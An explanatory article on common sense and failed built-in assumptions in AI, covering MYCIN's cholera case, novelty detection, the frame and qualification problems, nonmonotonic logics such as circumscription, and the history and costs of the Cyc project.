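# Common sense in AI, and how systems notice that their assumptions have failed

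## What are common sense and built-in assumptions in AI?

In artificial intelligence (AI), common sense means the everyday knowledge that people take for granted about objects, events and one another, and the ability to use it in new situations. Researchers have tried to give it to computer programs since 1958, when John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, wrote a paper on the idea. Every program also rests on built-in assumptions, conditions that must hold for it to work, and some of them eventually fail. When one does, a person usually notices that something is wrong and uses common sense to cope, but a program may do neither, and its output may look the same as before.

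McCarthy's *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) illustrates both gaps with MYCIN, a 1970s medical program for meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applies the knowledge of human specialists in one narrow field. A physician answered its questions about the patient's age, symptoms and laboratory results, using only single words or standard phrases. The program then applied a set of rules, each specifying an action to carry out when a pattern matched the facts in the database, and recommended a course of antibiotics. On the kinds of cases it was designed for, it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as experts in bacterial disease. But when a physician entered cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy remarked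 that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before the course ended.

Part of the trouble is missing everyday knowledge. MYCIN's variables could stand for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not for illness or death, so the program couldn't represent a patient who dies halfway through a treatment. It also didn't predict what a treatment would do. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the lecture, McCarthy pointed out that while an antibiotic works on cholera bacteria, the patient's damaged intestines keep losing fluid, which is likely to kill the patient.

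MYCIN also did not detect that the case lay outside its field. It replied "unrecognized response" when given bacteria that medicine came to understand only after work on the program had ended, such as the cause of Legionnaires' disease, but it gave advice in the usual form for cholera bacteria. McCarthy called such programs "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond their designers' intended scope and usually do not recognise their own limits. A brittle system fails abruptly just outside the conditions that suit it, without any sign that it has left them.

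These two faults need separate repairs. A new rule about replacing fluids would help the cholera patient but not patients with other diseases outside the program's field. A check that rejected intestinal infections would stop the bad advice, but the program still could not recommend the right treatment.

McCarthy did not conclude that MYCIN was useless, because a physician would presumably know that the diarrhoea needs treatment and would look elsewhere for how to treat it. When a member of the audience argued that a patient is safe only if at least two of the three parties (program, physician and patient) have common sense, McCarthy answered that the physician is supposed to supply it and that the program's own need for it was "not clear in the MYCIN case". He added that chess programs had none and did well. *What is common sense and what programs need it* (1983), a draft from his files,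 says, however, that until programs have some general common sense, a human must use his own to judge whether a program is usable in a given situation.

### Common sense knowledge and common sense reasoning

Common sense knowledge consists of facts about everyday objects, people and events that speakers assume everyone knows and so rarely state. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985), which describes a project to build a large store of such facts, characterizes it as the knowledge that encyclopedia writers assume their readers already have, such as the fact that an object cannot be in two places at once. McCarthy gave the example of a glass of water on his podium. Everyone knows that if he knocks it over, the glass will break, the water will spill within a fraction of a second, and none of it will splash as far as ten feet. Nobody works this out from the equations of fluid flow, which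 most people do not know and could not solve in time to get out of the way.

Common sense reasoning means drawing ordinary conclusions from such facts in new situations. For example, a person who knows that two colliding objects often make a noise can use that fact to make a noise, avoid making one, explain one, or explain why there was none. They can also work out that an intruder who steps on the gravel will set the dog barking. Rules like MYCIN's hold a fact only as part of one procedure, so McCarthy doubted that they could adequately represent the everyday world.

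In everyday reasoning, people also take back conclusions. Someone who learns that McCarthy has a car may conclude that he is worth asking for a ride, drop the idea on hearing that the car is being repaired, and return to it on hearing that the car will be ready in half an hour. AI researchers call reasoning nonmonotonic when a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion, which never happens in a mathematical proof.

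The line between knowledge and reasoning is not firm, because one programmer can build in as a method what another writes down as a fact, as McCarthy noted in *What Is Common Sense?*, another part of the lecture. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (Brachman and Levesque, 2021) shifts the emphasis away from both by defining common sense as the ability to use everyday knowledge effectively for practical ends. On this account, a person or machine that knows many obvious facts but does not apply the right one in time lacks common sense.

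### Three sources of built-in assumptions

MYCIN could work without common sense because its designers assumed the physician using the system would have it. Built-in assumptions like this one enter a system in different ways.

Designers write some built-in assumptions down. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) uses CartPole, a standard simulated task in which an agent (a program that acts in an environment) pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The paper's agent simulates both pushes before each move and picks the one with the better result. For this simulation, it stores values for gravity (9.8), the length of the pole (1.0) and the force of a push (10.0). Anyone can read these values, and a program can compare them with measurements.

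Other assumptions remain unstated. MYCIN contained no statement that a competent physician would deal with the fluid loss, and it could not have contained one, because its variables could not represent doctors.

A third group of assumptions comes from training data. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that sorts medical images by disease and is then given an image of a disease that was absent from its training data. An ordinary classifier assigns the image to one of the diseases it has learned. Its assumption that there are no other diseases comes from the selection of training images, not from a designer's decision.

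### Closed worlds, open worlds and novelty

How much these assumptions matter depends on whether an agent works in a closed world, where all possible objects and rules are known in advance, or an open world, where they are not. Designers of game-playing agents normally work in a closed world. As *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) observes, the default game does not change during play, and the only uncertainty comes from chance, such as dice rolls, and from the other players. Outside such games, developers can foresee only some new situations, so they cannot build every one into the agent, as *NovPhy* (2023), a set of tests of physical reasoning, explains. Boult and colleagues go further and conclude that any procedure that generates a list of possible changes defines a closed world, so an agent that can handle everything on the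 list has still not shown that it can handle an open one. SAIL-ON, a research programme of the United States defence agency DARPA, therefore kept the changes in its tests secret from the agents' designers.

Kejriwal and Thomas quote SAIL-ON's definition of novelty, which covers situations that violate an explicit or implicit assumption in an agent's model of the world. Under this definition, an event is not novel just because it is rare. *NovelCraft* (Feeney, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes novelties, which suggest that the model needs revision, from outliers, which are rare events that the model already accounts for.

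In a model of Monopoly with two fair dice, the probability of rolling three double sixes in a row is about 1 in 47,000. A player who sees this rare event has no reason to change the model. A total of 13 would be a reason, because two dice cannot produce it. Kejriwal and Thomas built a simulator that can increase the number of dice to between three and five, and a single roll may be enough to reveal the change. They also mention a biased die, which is harder to detect because the model allows every total it helps to produce. The evidence has to build up over many rolls, and somebody has to decide how much is enough.

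### Detection, diagnosis and adaptation

A system that meets a novelty must detect that something has changed, diagnose what changed, and adapt its behaviour so that the task still succeeds. This sequence is older than the research on open worlds. *Ontologies for reasoning about failures in AI systems* (Schmill et al., 2007) divides the handling of a disturbance into noting an anomaly, assessing it and guiding a response into place.

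Another change to Monopoly from Kejriwal and Thomas illustrates the stages. A player may build houses on a property only after acquiring every property of its colour. On the United States board, the two most expensive properties, Boardwalk and Park Place, make up the dark blue group. Suppose Boardwalk alone turns lime-green, a colour that no other property has. An agent detects the change if it registers the unfamiliar colour. It diagnoses the change if it works out that Boardwalk and Park Place now each form their own group. It adapts if it then buys either one and starts building without waiting to acquire the other. If both properties had turned lime-green, there would have been just as much to detect but no reason to play differently, because they would still form one group.

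A system can fail at detection, diagnosis or adaptation. MYCIN's "unrecognized response" was a crude form of detection, with no diagnosis or adaptation after it. Adaptation may also be unnecessary. Holder and colleagues report from SAIL-ON that performance after a change did not depend directly on accurate detection, partly because some agents used methods that the change did not affect. Continued good performance therefore does not show that an agent detected the change.

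### Silence and false alarm

A detector can go wrong by staying silent when something relevant has changed, or by raising a false alarm when nothing relevant has.

An assumption can fail silently because the change is not directly observable. *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (2021) gives the example of a tennis ball that is bouncier than the ones a player is used to. It looks the same, so the player can notice the difference only from how it behaves after an impact. Similarly, the CartPole agent does not observe gravity. It receives only four numbers: the position and velocity of the cart, the angle of the pole and the speed at which that angle changes. If gravity changes, the agent can detect this only from movements that differ from its predictions.

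A detector that reacts to every failed prediction runs the opposite risk, that of reporting changes that make no difference to the task. Boult and colleagues measured two quantities in CartPole. Dissimilarity is the average squared difference between the states that follow the same action in the old world and in the new one. Regret is the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best available action, where the loss is 1 if the pole tips or the cart runs beyond its limit and 0 otherwise. When they changed the force of the push, dissimilarity grew with the size of the change. But over a wide range of forces, the agent balanced the pole just as well while still assuming the old value. It failed only when the push was too weak to counter gravity or strong enough to throw the pole past its limit.

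Designers manage this conflict with a threshold. The agent in *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023) uses rules to predict the effect of each action. It reports a novelty when the same rule fails *n* times in a row, or when its prediction fails on more than *n* consecutive visits to the same state. The experiments used *n* = 2. With *n* = 1, the agent would report a novelty after a single failure of a rule, and with *n* = 10 it would act on a false rule ten times before reacting. The agent may never report a fault that appears only every other time, because each correct prediction in between resets the count.

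No threshold eliminates both kinds of error. Feeney and colleagues recommend choosing one based on how much harm each error would do in the task. In their tests on scenes from a modified version of Minecraft, the methods with the best scores averaged over all thresholds sometimes did worse than simpler methods when the priority was to keep false alarms rare.

### Why the two problems belong together

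A system gains little from noticing a failed assumption if it has no other knowledge to fall back on. Lenat and colleagues made this the main argument for common sense in machines. They wrote that people cope with the unexpected by drawing on increasingly general knowledge as their specific expertise stops applying. People turn to general knowledge reluctantly because it is less powerful, but it applies to far more situations. It includes encyclopedic facts, common sense, and analogies from distant fields. For example, a doctor who is stuck may think of the disease as an enemy in combat and arrive at the idea of containing the infection. Expert systems had only specific expertise, and on this account they were brittle because they lacked the more general knowledge.

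Brachman and Levesque describe the same fallback in terms of behaviour. Much of daily life is routine, and when something unusual interrupts the routine, people turn first to common sense. It quickly gives them a plausible explanation or a next step, and if that fails, they turn to slower analysis.

Anderson and Perlis (2005), at the University of Maryland, argued in *Logic, self-awareness and self-improvement* that a system could overcome brittleness by monitoring itself, noticing when something was wrong and changing its own decision-making where necessary. *The metacognitive loop I*, a related paper, goes further and holds that common sense reasoning under disturbance consists largely of noticing the problem, assessing it and guiding a response.

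The cholera case is a reason not to rely on either remedy alone. Lenat and colleagues describe a program that falls back on general knowledge when its expert knowledge fails to apply. But MYCIN's rules did apply, in the sense that their patterns matched and produced a recommendation, so the program would not have consulted general knowledge unless something prompted it to. A monitor might have detected that the patient was getting worse when the rules implied recovery, but it would have had no means of connecting the decline to lost fluid.

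A system can thus notice a change without understanding it. It can also have good knowledge of the everyday world without checking it against the case at hand. Brachman and Levesque saw this second fault in much of the work on common sense up to 2021. They compared the programs to calculators for facts, which draw conclusions when a user supplies premises and asks a question, but have no goals of their own that would lead them to ask one. Such a program might answer correctly that untreated cholera can kill a patient through fluid loss, and still prescribe two weeks of tetracycline if nothing in its operation made it consider that danger.

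## Why could the exceptions to everyday rules not be written down in advance?

In 1958, McCarthy proposed a program called the Advice Taker. People would improve its behaviour by telling it facts, much as they tell one another, without needing to know how it worked inside. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960) set out the design before anyone had programmed it. The facts would be sentences of formal logic, and the program would carry out any command it deduced. McCarthy defined a program as having common sense if it deduces for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it already knows and what people tell it.

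### Getting to the airport

In McCarthy's example, a man sitting at his desk at home wants to be at the airport. McCarthy counts sixteen premises that the program needs. Five give locations: `at(I, desk)`, `at(desk, home)`, `at(car, home)`, `at(home, county)` and `at(airport, county)`. Another rule says that anything at a place is also at any larger place around it, so a man at his desk is also at home. Two rules cover travel. A person can walk between any two points of a walkable place, and can drive between two points of a drivable place if he is at his car and the car is at the starting point. The home is walkable and the county is drivable. Going somewhere results in being there. The goal is `want(at(I, airport))`. The remaining premises say that steps that lead on from one another make up a plan, and that if a plan leads from the present situation to something wanted, the program should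 do the first step.

The deduction takes eight lines. The man can get from his desk to the car by walking, and from the car to the airport by driving. The rules about plans join the two steps, and the last line is `do(go(desk, car, walking))`. Deducing that line triggers the action.

McCarthy required every premise except the goal and the man's current location to be something that anyone who can find their way around would already know. Supplying facts tailored to the problem would have amounted to solving it for the program.

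In the recorded discussion, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said that McCarthy's paper belonged in the "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He argued that the conclusion does not follow from the premises in any serious sense. A taxi might be cheaper, or the traveller might do better to cancel his flight. The right action also depends on the time, the distance and the speed of the car, none of which the premises mention. A sound argument would have to be many orders of magnitude more complex. Bar-Hillel also asked how a machine with millions of facts in its memory would pick out the few relevant to the problem, a question McCarthy had put off to another paper.

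McCarthy replied that he had meant the example as a way to think about kinds of reasoning, not as a practical travel problem. He had left out sentences such as "it is possible to drive from my home to the airport" because a county with *n* known places would need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 of them. A hundred places would need 4,950 sentences, which nobody memorizes, and one general rule can replace them. He did concede that he could not guarantee the premises, though he intended the logic to be faultless. Oliver Selfridge, another speaker, didn't think this mattered much, because he had never heard of anyone drawing correct conclusions from correct premises.

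Their remaining disagreement was over McCarthy's claim that the conceptual difficulties were already present in an example of this size, and that solving them would make it easy to add complexity. He was right that the difficulties appear in small examples, as those below show, but his prediction about adding complexity held up less well.

### What an action leaves unchanged

The airport premises don't include times. `at(car, home)` is always true, so the program never has to check whether the car is still there once the man has walked to it. In the 1960s McCarthy addressed this with the situation calculus, a way of writing logic in which every changeable fact has an extra argument for the situation in which it holds. A situation is the state of the world at one moment, and a fluent is a property that can differ between situations. `result(a, s)` is the situation that follows when action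 *a* happens in situation *s*.

Take a robot in a house with one cup and one lamp. It has four actions, and a designer wants to keep track of four properties. Describing what the actions do is easy. For the lamp, the designer writes `lit(result(switch-on, s))`, which means that the lamp is lit after the robot switches it on. Now the robot switches on the lamp in the study and goes to the kitchen. Is the lamp still lit? Anyone would say yes, but the program cannot deduce it, because nothing in the axioms rules out that walking to the kitchen puts lamps out. The designer has to add:

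`lit(s) → lit(result(go(kitchen), s))`

An axiom like this one, which states that an action leaves a property alone, is a frame axiom. The designer needs one for every "stays" in this table:

| Action | Robot's room | Cup's room | Cup in hand | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to another room | changes | stays | stays | stays |
| Grasp the cup | stays | stays | changes | stays |
| Let go of the cup | stays | stays | changes | stays |
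| Switch on the lamp | stays | stays | stays | changes |

That makes four axioms about what changes and twelve about what stays the same. *The Frame Problem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, puts the number of frame axioms at almost *M* × *N* for *M* actions and *N* properties, since most actions leave most properties unchanged. If the robot had 100 actions and 500 properties to track, and each action changed five of them, the designer would write 500 axioms for what changed and 49,500 for what stayed the same.

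The frame problem is the difficulty of stating in logic everything that an action leaves unchanged. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes came upon it in 1969 when they tried to formalise a telephone call, as *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* recounts. They wrote down what happens when a person looks up a number and dials it, but could not prove that he still had a telephone after closing the phone book. In a world as small as the robot's, one can write out what each action leaves unchanged. McCarthy accepted in *The Frame Problem Today* (1987) that these statements, called frame axioms, can be written out when there are few actions and few properties.

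Even in the small world, one of the twelve statements is false. Going to another room leaves the cup where it is only if the robot is not carrying it. The designer can add that condition, but if the cup the robot carries has a spoon in it, the spoon moves too. The ramification problem is the difficulty of recording all such indirect effects. A general law that whatever is in the cup is in the same room as the cup only partly solves this. When the robot carries the cup from the study to the kitchen, the law holds if the spoon came along, but also if the spoon stayed in the study and is no longer in the cup. Each outcome changes one fact about the spoon and preserves another, so preferring the outcome with the fewest changes does not decide between them.

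### Conditions without end

Axioms about the effects of actions have their own problem, which is that no one can list every condition they depend on. Switching on a lamp lights it only if the bulb works, the lamp is plugged in and the house has power. This is called the qualification problem, and McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) gave the standard example. A person can cross a river in a rowboat if the oars and rowlocks are present, unbroken and fit each other. Adding many more conditions makes the rule almost impossible to apply, and someone will still think of another.

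The missionaries and cannibals puzzle is a harder case of the same problem. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines giving the puzzle to a man who proposes walking half a mile upstream to a bridge. The puzzle does not mention a bridge, but it does not rule one out. Once the questioner excludes bridges, the man proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When he is shown the intended solution, he objects that the boat may leak or that a sea monster may swallow it.

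Ordinary logic cannot refute someone who answers the missionaries and cannibals puzzle by proposing a bridge. The questioner could declare that the boat is the only way across and that nothing can go wrong with it, but McCarthy called this cheating, because people solve the puzzle without being told so. Such a declaration would also be useless outside puzzles, where nobody is in a position to make it.

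The exceptions could not be written down in advance for two reasons, and a faster computer helps with neither. First, the list has no end. Second, even a long finite list would defeat its purpose, because a program that reasons by deduction must prove that each exception is absent before it can use the rule. For example, it would have to prove that no sea monster was near before concluding that the boat would get it across.

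Some of McCarthy's contemporaries suggested using probabilities instead, treating a bridge as merely unlikely. McCarthy replied that people settle on the reading without bridges and sea monsters before they even think of such things, so they have no list of possibilities to assign probabilities to.

### Rules that allow for exceptions

Deduction cannot handle unlisted exceptions, because a proof remains valid when new facts are added. Suppose a designer writes that all birds fly, and later that penguins are birds and do not fly. Once the program is given a fact about a particular penguin, its facts contradict each other, and every sentence follows from a contradiction. The designer could instead write a rule for birds that are not penguins, ostriches, newly hatched and so on, but as with the rowboat, the list of exceptions could never be completed.

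Around 1980 several researchers published formal logics for nonmonotonic reasoning. The Canadian computer scientist Raymond Reiter added default rules to ordinary logic. For birds, the rule has this form:

`bird(x) : M flies(x) / flies(x)`

The letter M stands for "it is consistent to believe". If *x* is a bird, and its flying does not contradict the program's beliefs, the program may conclude that *x* flies. The designer can therefore leave the exceptions out of the rule, and the program does not have to disprove them.

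Applying defaults until no more of them apply produces what Reiter called an extension, a consistent set of beliefs. There may be more than one extension. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, give the example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. If Quakers are by default pacifists and Republicans by default are not, one extension makes Nixon a pacifist and the other makes him not a pacifist. Reiter held that a reasoner picks one extension and works within it until new information forces a change. Hanks and McDermott objected that no procedure exists for isolating a single extension. They counted a sentence as a conclusion only if it held in every extension, which leaves open whether Nixon was a pacifist.

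McCarthy's own proposal, circumscription, works by keeping some chosen property as rare as the facts permit. Let *A*(*P*) be what the program knows about a property *P*. Circumscribing *P* adds, for every property Φ that one might put in its place:

`A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))`

Suppose the known facts about a property *P* would also be true of another property Φ, and everything that has Φ also has *P*. Then everything that has *P* also has Φ. This means that the only things with property *P* are those that must have it. If a program knows that A, B and C are blocks, it may conclude that they are the only blocks. If it then learns that D is also a block, it can no longer draw that conclusion.

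A program that assumed the river puzzle contained as few objects as possible would rule out the bridge, but also the oars. McCarthy therefore treated "something wrong with the boat" as a kind of thing that may or may not exist, and let the program assume that no such thing exists unless its facts require one.

McCarthy (1984), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, made the device general by minimising abnormality. With a predicate `ab` for "abnormal", the facts about birds take three lines:

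`bird(x) ∧ ¬ab(x) → flies(x)`

`penguin(x) → bird(x) ∧ ¬flies(x)`

`bird(Tweety)`

The program compares all the possible worlds in which these sentences are true and keeps those with as few abnormal things as possible. It has to let the sets of penguins and flying things vary in the comparison. The 1980 definition held everything but the minimised property fixed, so it would also have kept worlds where Tweety does not fly. Nothing forces Tweety to be abnormal, so Tweety flies. If someone now adds `penguin(Tweety)`, then Tweety does not fly, and by the rule on the first line must be abnormal. The new sentence removes the earlier conclusion without any change to the existing lines, and ostriches can be handled by adding one more.

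### A gun that unloads itself

The same predicate promised to do away with frame axioms. Instead of thousands of sentences about lamps that stay lit, the designer writes a single one:

`T(f, s) ∧ ¬AB(f, e, s) → T(f, result(e, s))`

If fact *f* is true in situation *s*, and event *e* is not abnormal in how it affects *f*, then *f* is still true after *e*. Minimising `AB` ought to give the usual assumption that things stay as they are unless there is a reason for them to change.

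Hanks and McDermott, at Yale, tried this on a story with three events. Someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots a person who is alive at the start. Under the axioms, loading a gun makes it loaded, and shooting a person with a loaded gun kills him. The axioms also count that shot as abnormal with respect to his being alive. No axiom covers waiting, so waiting should change nothing.

In the intended reading, the gun stays loaded during the wait and the person dies. This reading has one abnormality, the shot's effect on the person's life. No reading can have fewer, because if everything persisted until the shot, the gun would be loaded and the shot would be abnormal. In another reading, the only abnormality is that the gun becomes unloaded during the wait, so the shot does nothing and the person survives. Neither reading's abnormalities include the other's, so both are minimal. The logic supports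 only conclusions that hold in both readings, so we can conclude only that the person is either alive or dead after the shot.

Hanks and McDermott found the same two answers in Reiter's default logic and in the logic that McDermott had helped to design. They traced the problem to time. A reasoner who starts at the beginning and assumes normality at each step concludes that the victim dies. One who starts at the end, assumes that the shot was normal and works backwards concludes that the gun was unloaded. Their colleague Yoav Shoham proposed preferring the interpretations in which abnormal things happen as late as possible. This gives the right answer here, but Hanks and McDermott pointed out that if years had passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to doubt that the gun was still loaded.

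Their complaint extended beyond this one story. They argued that the preference for late abnormalities is itself the theory of how to reason about time, and that somebody had to discover it by thinking about guns and waiting. Writing it into a logic afterwards adds little. They concluded that their result cast doubt on the hope that one simple, general extension of logic would capture everyday reasoning on any subject.

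However, the unwanted reading is the best explanation if the person turns out to be alive after the shot. Adding that fact to the axioms rules out the intended reading and leaves only the one in which the gun became unloaded during the wait. The logic can therefore find an explanation for a surprising fact, but only if someone has added that fact to the axioms. Researchers later developed this use of the logic into methods of diagnosis.

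### One axiom for each property

In 1991 Reiter published a way round the difficulty that needs no minimising while the program runs. The designer goes through the properties one at a time and lists, for each, every action that can make it true and every action that can make it false. For the robot's cup and lamp:

`holds(result(a, s)) ↔ a = grasp ∨ (holds(s) ∧ a ≠ let-go)`

`lit(result(a, s)) ↔ a = switch-on ∨ lit(s)`

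The robot holds the cup after an action if the action was grasping the cup, or if the robot already held it and the action was not letting go. Reiter called rules of this form successor state axioms. Four of them replace the sixteen that the table required, and the larger robot needs 500 instead of 50,000, though some of the 500 will be long.

The Yale story now has one answer, reached by ordinary deduction. Only loading makes the gun loaded, and its axiom lists no action that unloads it, so the gun is still loaded after the wait and the person dies. The designer still assumes something beyond the evidence, but does so earlier, when writing the axiom. By using the two-way arrow, the designer in effect declares that the list of causes is complete. That assumption is written into the axiom, and if it turns out that lamps also go out when a bulb burns through, someone has to rewrite it.

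Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, says that successor state axioms solve the representational part of the frame problem but not the inferential part. The program stores fewer sentences, but it may still have to carry each fact forward one action at a time. If the larger robot updates its whole description of the world this way through a plan of twenty actions, it applies an axiom 10,000 times and nearly always finds that nothing has changed.

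The ramification and qualification problems also remain. The axiom for the cup's room must mention going somewhere with the cup in hand, and the axiom for the spoon must mention going somewhere with a cup that has the spoon in it. The designer has to think of both cases, and also of the conditions under which an action is possible, which go into a separate axiom.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless calls the frame problem, in its technical form, "more-or-less solved", with good reason. The task was to say briefly that most things stay the same, and logicians have ways of doing that. Philosophers took from the problem a question closer to Bar-Hillel's, about how to pick out the facts that matter. When the tea-making robot takes a cup from the cupboard, it has to know which of its beliefs to reconsider. Most programs leave alone every belief that the action did not directly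 touch, a policy that McDermott called letting sleeping dogs lie. This is fast, but it overlooks the spoon. McDermott defended the policy by saying that people also fail to foresee the consequences of what they do. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that human fallibility may excuse a limit on what a program considers, but it does not tell the designer where to draw it. That reply seems right, and it applies to successor state axioms too, since a designer who writes one has already decided which causes are worth listing.

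### Exceptions that nobody mentions

Suppose the robot leaves the cup in the study and goes to the kitchen, and someone takes the cup while the robot is away. The robot's axioms still imply that the cup is in the study, and they will imply the same an hour later and after any number of further actions, because none of the robot's own actions has moved it. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *KR & R*, list this among the limitations of the basic situation calculus, which represents only known actions, not hidden outside actions or unnamed events.

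Default logic and circumscription handle a wrong assumption better. If the robot returns and records that the desk is empty, a program with an abnormality predicate can give up the belief that the cup stayed put. With successor state axioms, the same report only contradicts the theory. In either case the robot has to look first, and nothing in the axioms would make it look, because they are consistent and imply that the cup is in the study.

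When people deal with each other, one of them often has a duty to mention any exception. In *Common Sense Reasoning*, McCarthy imagined a customer who orders a bird cage and receives one without a top. A judge would let him refuse to pay. But if the builder adds a top and the customer complains that his penguin doesn't need one, the judge would side with the builder, because the customer should have said that his bird could not fly. Under this convention, people can reasonably assume that nothing is unusual unless someone says so. The same convention holds for puzzles, which is why it is irritating when someone solves one with a helicopter that the puzzle didn't mention. It does not hold for a real boat, which can have a leak that nobody has mentioned.

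McCarthy wrote that someone solving a puzzle can take the result of circumscription as settled, but someone standing at a real river should treat it as a conjecture. The conclusion that the boat is usable is correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account. A program that had made a plan based on such a conjecture might carry it out at once, or it might first look for more facts that would change the plan. McCarthy left that choice open, and circumscription doesn't determine which option to take or what a cautious program should look for. A program that inspected the boat for every possible fault before pushing off would still need an endless list of faults to check.

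## What did four decades of writing common sense by hand in Cyc show?

While logicians looked for rules that tolerate unlisted exceptions, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to write down everyday facts. He began the Cyc project in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, moved it to a company called Cycorp in the mid-1990s, and directed it until his death in 2023.

### A store large enough to learn from

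In 1985 Lenat and colleagues named brittleness and the labour of entering knowledge as two obstacles to building large programs. They hoped to cure brittleness by giving a program general knowledge to fall back on. They also expected a large store of knowledge to make it easier to add more, because people learn something new by finding a similar thing they already know and noting the differences. A child who asks whether a Volkswagen will grow up to be a big car is making a mistaken comparison of this kind.

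Builders of expert systems already did this when they wrote a new rule by copying an old one and editing it. They seldom found a close match in a program with a couple of hundred rules, but they usually would in a huge knowledge base, and Cyc could do some of the editing. For example, if Cyc held a rule about using infiltrators to undermine an enemy, and also an analogy between medicine and war, it could propose a medical version of the rule and make most of the substitutions.

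In a 1995 progress report, Lenat explained why he had not built a program that learns from text. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", the word "they" means the police. Replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes it mean the demonstrators. Lenat held that word statistics cannot settle such cases, but that they are trivial for a program that knows a little about police and demonstrators. A program needs this knowledge before it can read, so it cannot get the knowledge by reading. His solution was to write about a million axioms by hand first. From the mid-1990s, the program would then collect more through language and machine learning.

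The hypothesis therefore implied two predictions, either of which could be wrong even if the other was right. The first was that a program with enough everyday knowledge would cope with problems its builders had not foreseen. The second was that the program would learn by reading once it passed a certain size.

### How Cyc works

The first version of Cyc stored knowledge in frames, which are forms with named slots. Even a plain statement caused trouble because it could have several meanings. When an encyclopaedia article says that grebes have small wings, this could mean small in absolute length, or small compared with what one would expect of a water bird, what one would expect from the rest of the grebe, other water birds' wings, the average length of the grebe's own body parts, or the usual proportion of wing to body in water birds. The last was the intended meaning. Lenat and colleagues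 gave each of the six meanings its own kind of slot.

Frames were awkward for expressing a relation among three things ("Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio"), beliefs and wishes, and statements about other statements, so the team moved to formal logic with some extensions. Each entry, called an assertion, is true by default, so a later fact can override it, as in the nonmonotonic logics. Cyc decides doubtful cases by collecting and comparing the arguments for and against. Lenat had dropped numerical probabilities because nobody knew the right values, and dozens of people inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules would have produced chaos.

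Cyc also puts each assertion in a context, or microtheory, which groups assertions that share the same assumptions. For example, Lenat's assertion that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts belongs to a context that assumes adequate light and people who can see. Another context, for total darkness, contains the assertion that you cannot see anything. These assertions would contradict each other in a single list, but each holds in its own context. When Cyc imports an assertion into another context, it also has to import any assumptions from the original context that the new one does not share.

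This turns some built-in assumptions into data that a program can inspect. But it covers only the assumptions an author thought to record, and someone still has to work out which context a new case belongs to. By 2010 there were more than 20,000 microtheories, and a trained specialist could take several minutes to choose the right one for a single fact.

Here is a short inference of the kind Cyc makes. A personnel table says that an employee called Ana was born in 1990 and hired in 1985. In simplified notation, the table supplies the first two lines and everyday knowledge the other two:

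`(born Ana 1990)`

`(hired Ana 1985)`

`(implies (hired ?person ?year) (alive ?person ?year))`

`(implies (and (born ?person ?birth) (earlier ?year ?birth)) (not (alive ?person ?year)))`

The words with question marks are variables. If Ana and 1985 are put into the third line, it follows that she was alive in 1985. The fourth line, with 1990 as her year of birth, implies that she was not. Because these conclusions contradict each other, Cyc can report that something in the table is probably wrong. A database programmer could catch this error by comparing two columns, but that check would catch nothing else. Cyc can also use the fourth line to catch a wedding dated before the bride's birth, once it has the fact that only living people marry. Lenat reported a working prototype that caught employees hired before they were born and others listed as their own emergency contacts.

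Finding the right four lines among a million is the hard part. A general theorem prover can in principle find them, but it is slow, so the team added inference modules that each handle one pattern quickly. One module might handle categories that exclude each other. Cyc had two kinds of representation with their own inference engines in 1986, about 20 in 1990 and eventually more than 1,100. The modules post partial results to a shared workspace for other modules to use. By 2007 the staff had found that the system ran faster without its most general reasoner, and in 2010 they switched that reasoner off.

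To make Cyc faster, its developers gave up completeness, the guarantee that the program finds every conclusion that follows from its assertions. When Cyc fails to answer, the fact may be missing, or no module may have reached it in time.

### Estimates and costs

Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) estimates that by 2022, the year before Lenat's death, the project had produced about 30 million assertions and used about $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. Liu pieced these figures together from what Lenat, Cycorp and journalists had disclosed.

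The first plan was much smaller. According to Liu, the team meant to encode 400 encyclopaedia articles by 1988 and 30,000 by 1993, at about one person-day per paragraph, and most articles had only one paragraph. The estimate for both stages was 150 person-years. Later accounts say that Lenat estimated in 1986 that the work would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years.

If that figure is right, the estimates were low by about half for labour and by a factor of more than a hundred for size. In 1995 Lenat counted about a million axioms and 100,000 concepts, after what he called a person-century of work. WIRED's *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* reported 15 million rules in 2016, and Cycorp claimed tens of millions in *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021).

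These counts do not all measure the same thing. The team once estimated that writing and testing a single rule took 80 minutes. At that rate, 30 million would take 20,000 person-years, ten times what Liu thinks the project used. Most of the entries must have taken much less time than a tested rule, perhaps because they were simple facts or because software helped to enter them. Lenat called the number of assertions a red herring. Cyc had entries for about a thousand occupations, and one assertion that different occupations rarely overlap made a million others like "surgeons are rarely masons" unnecessary.

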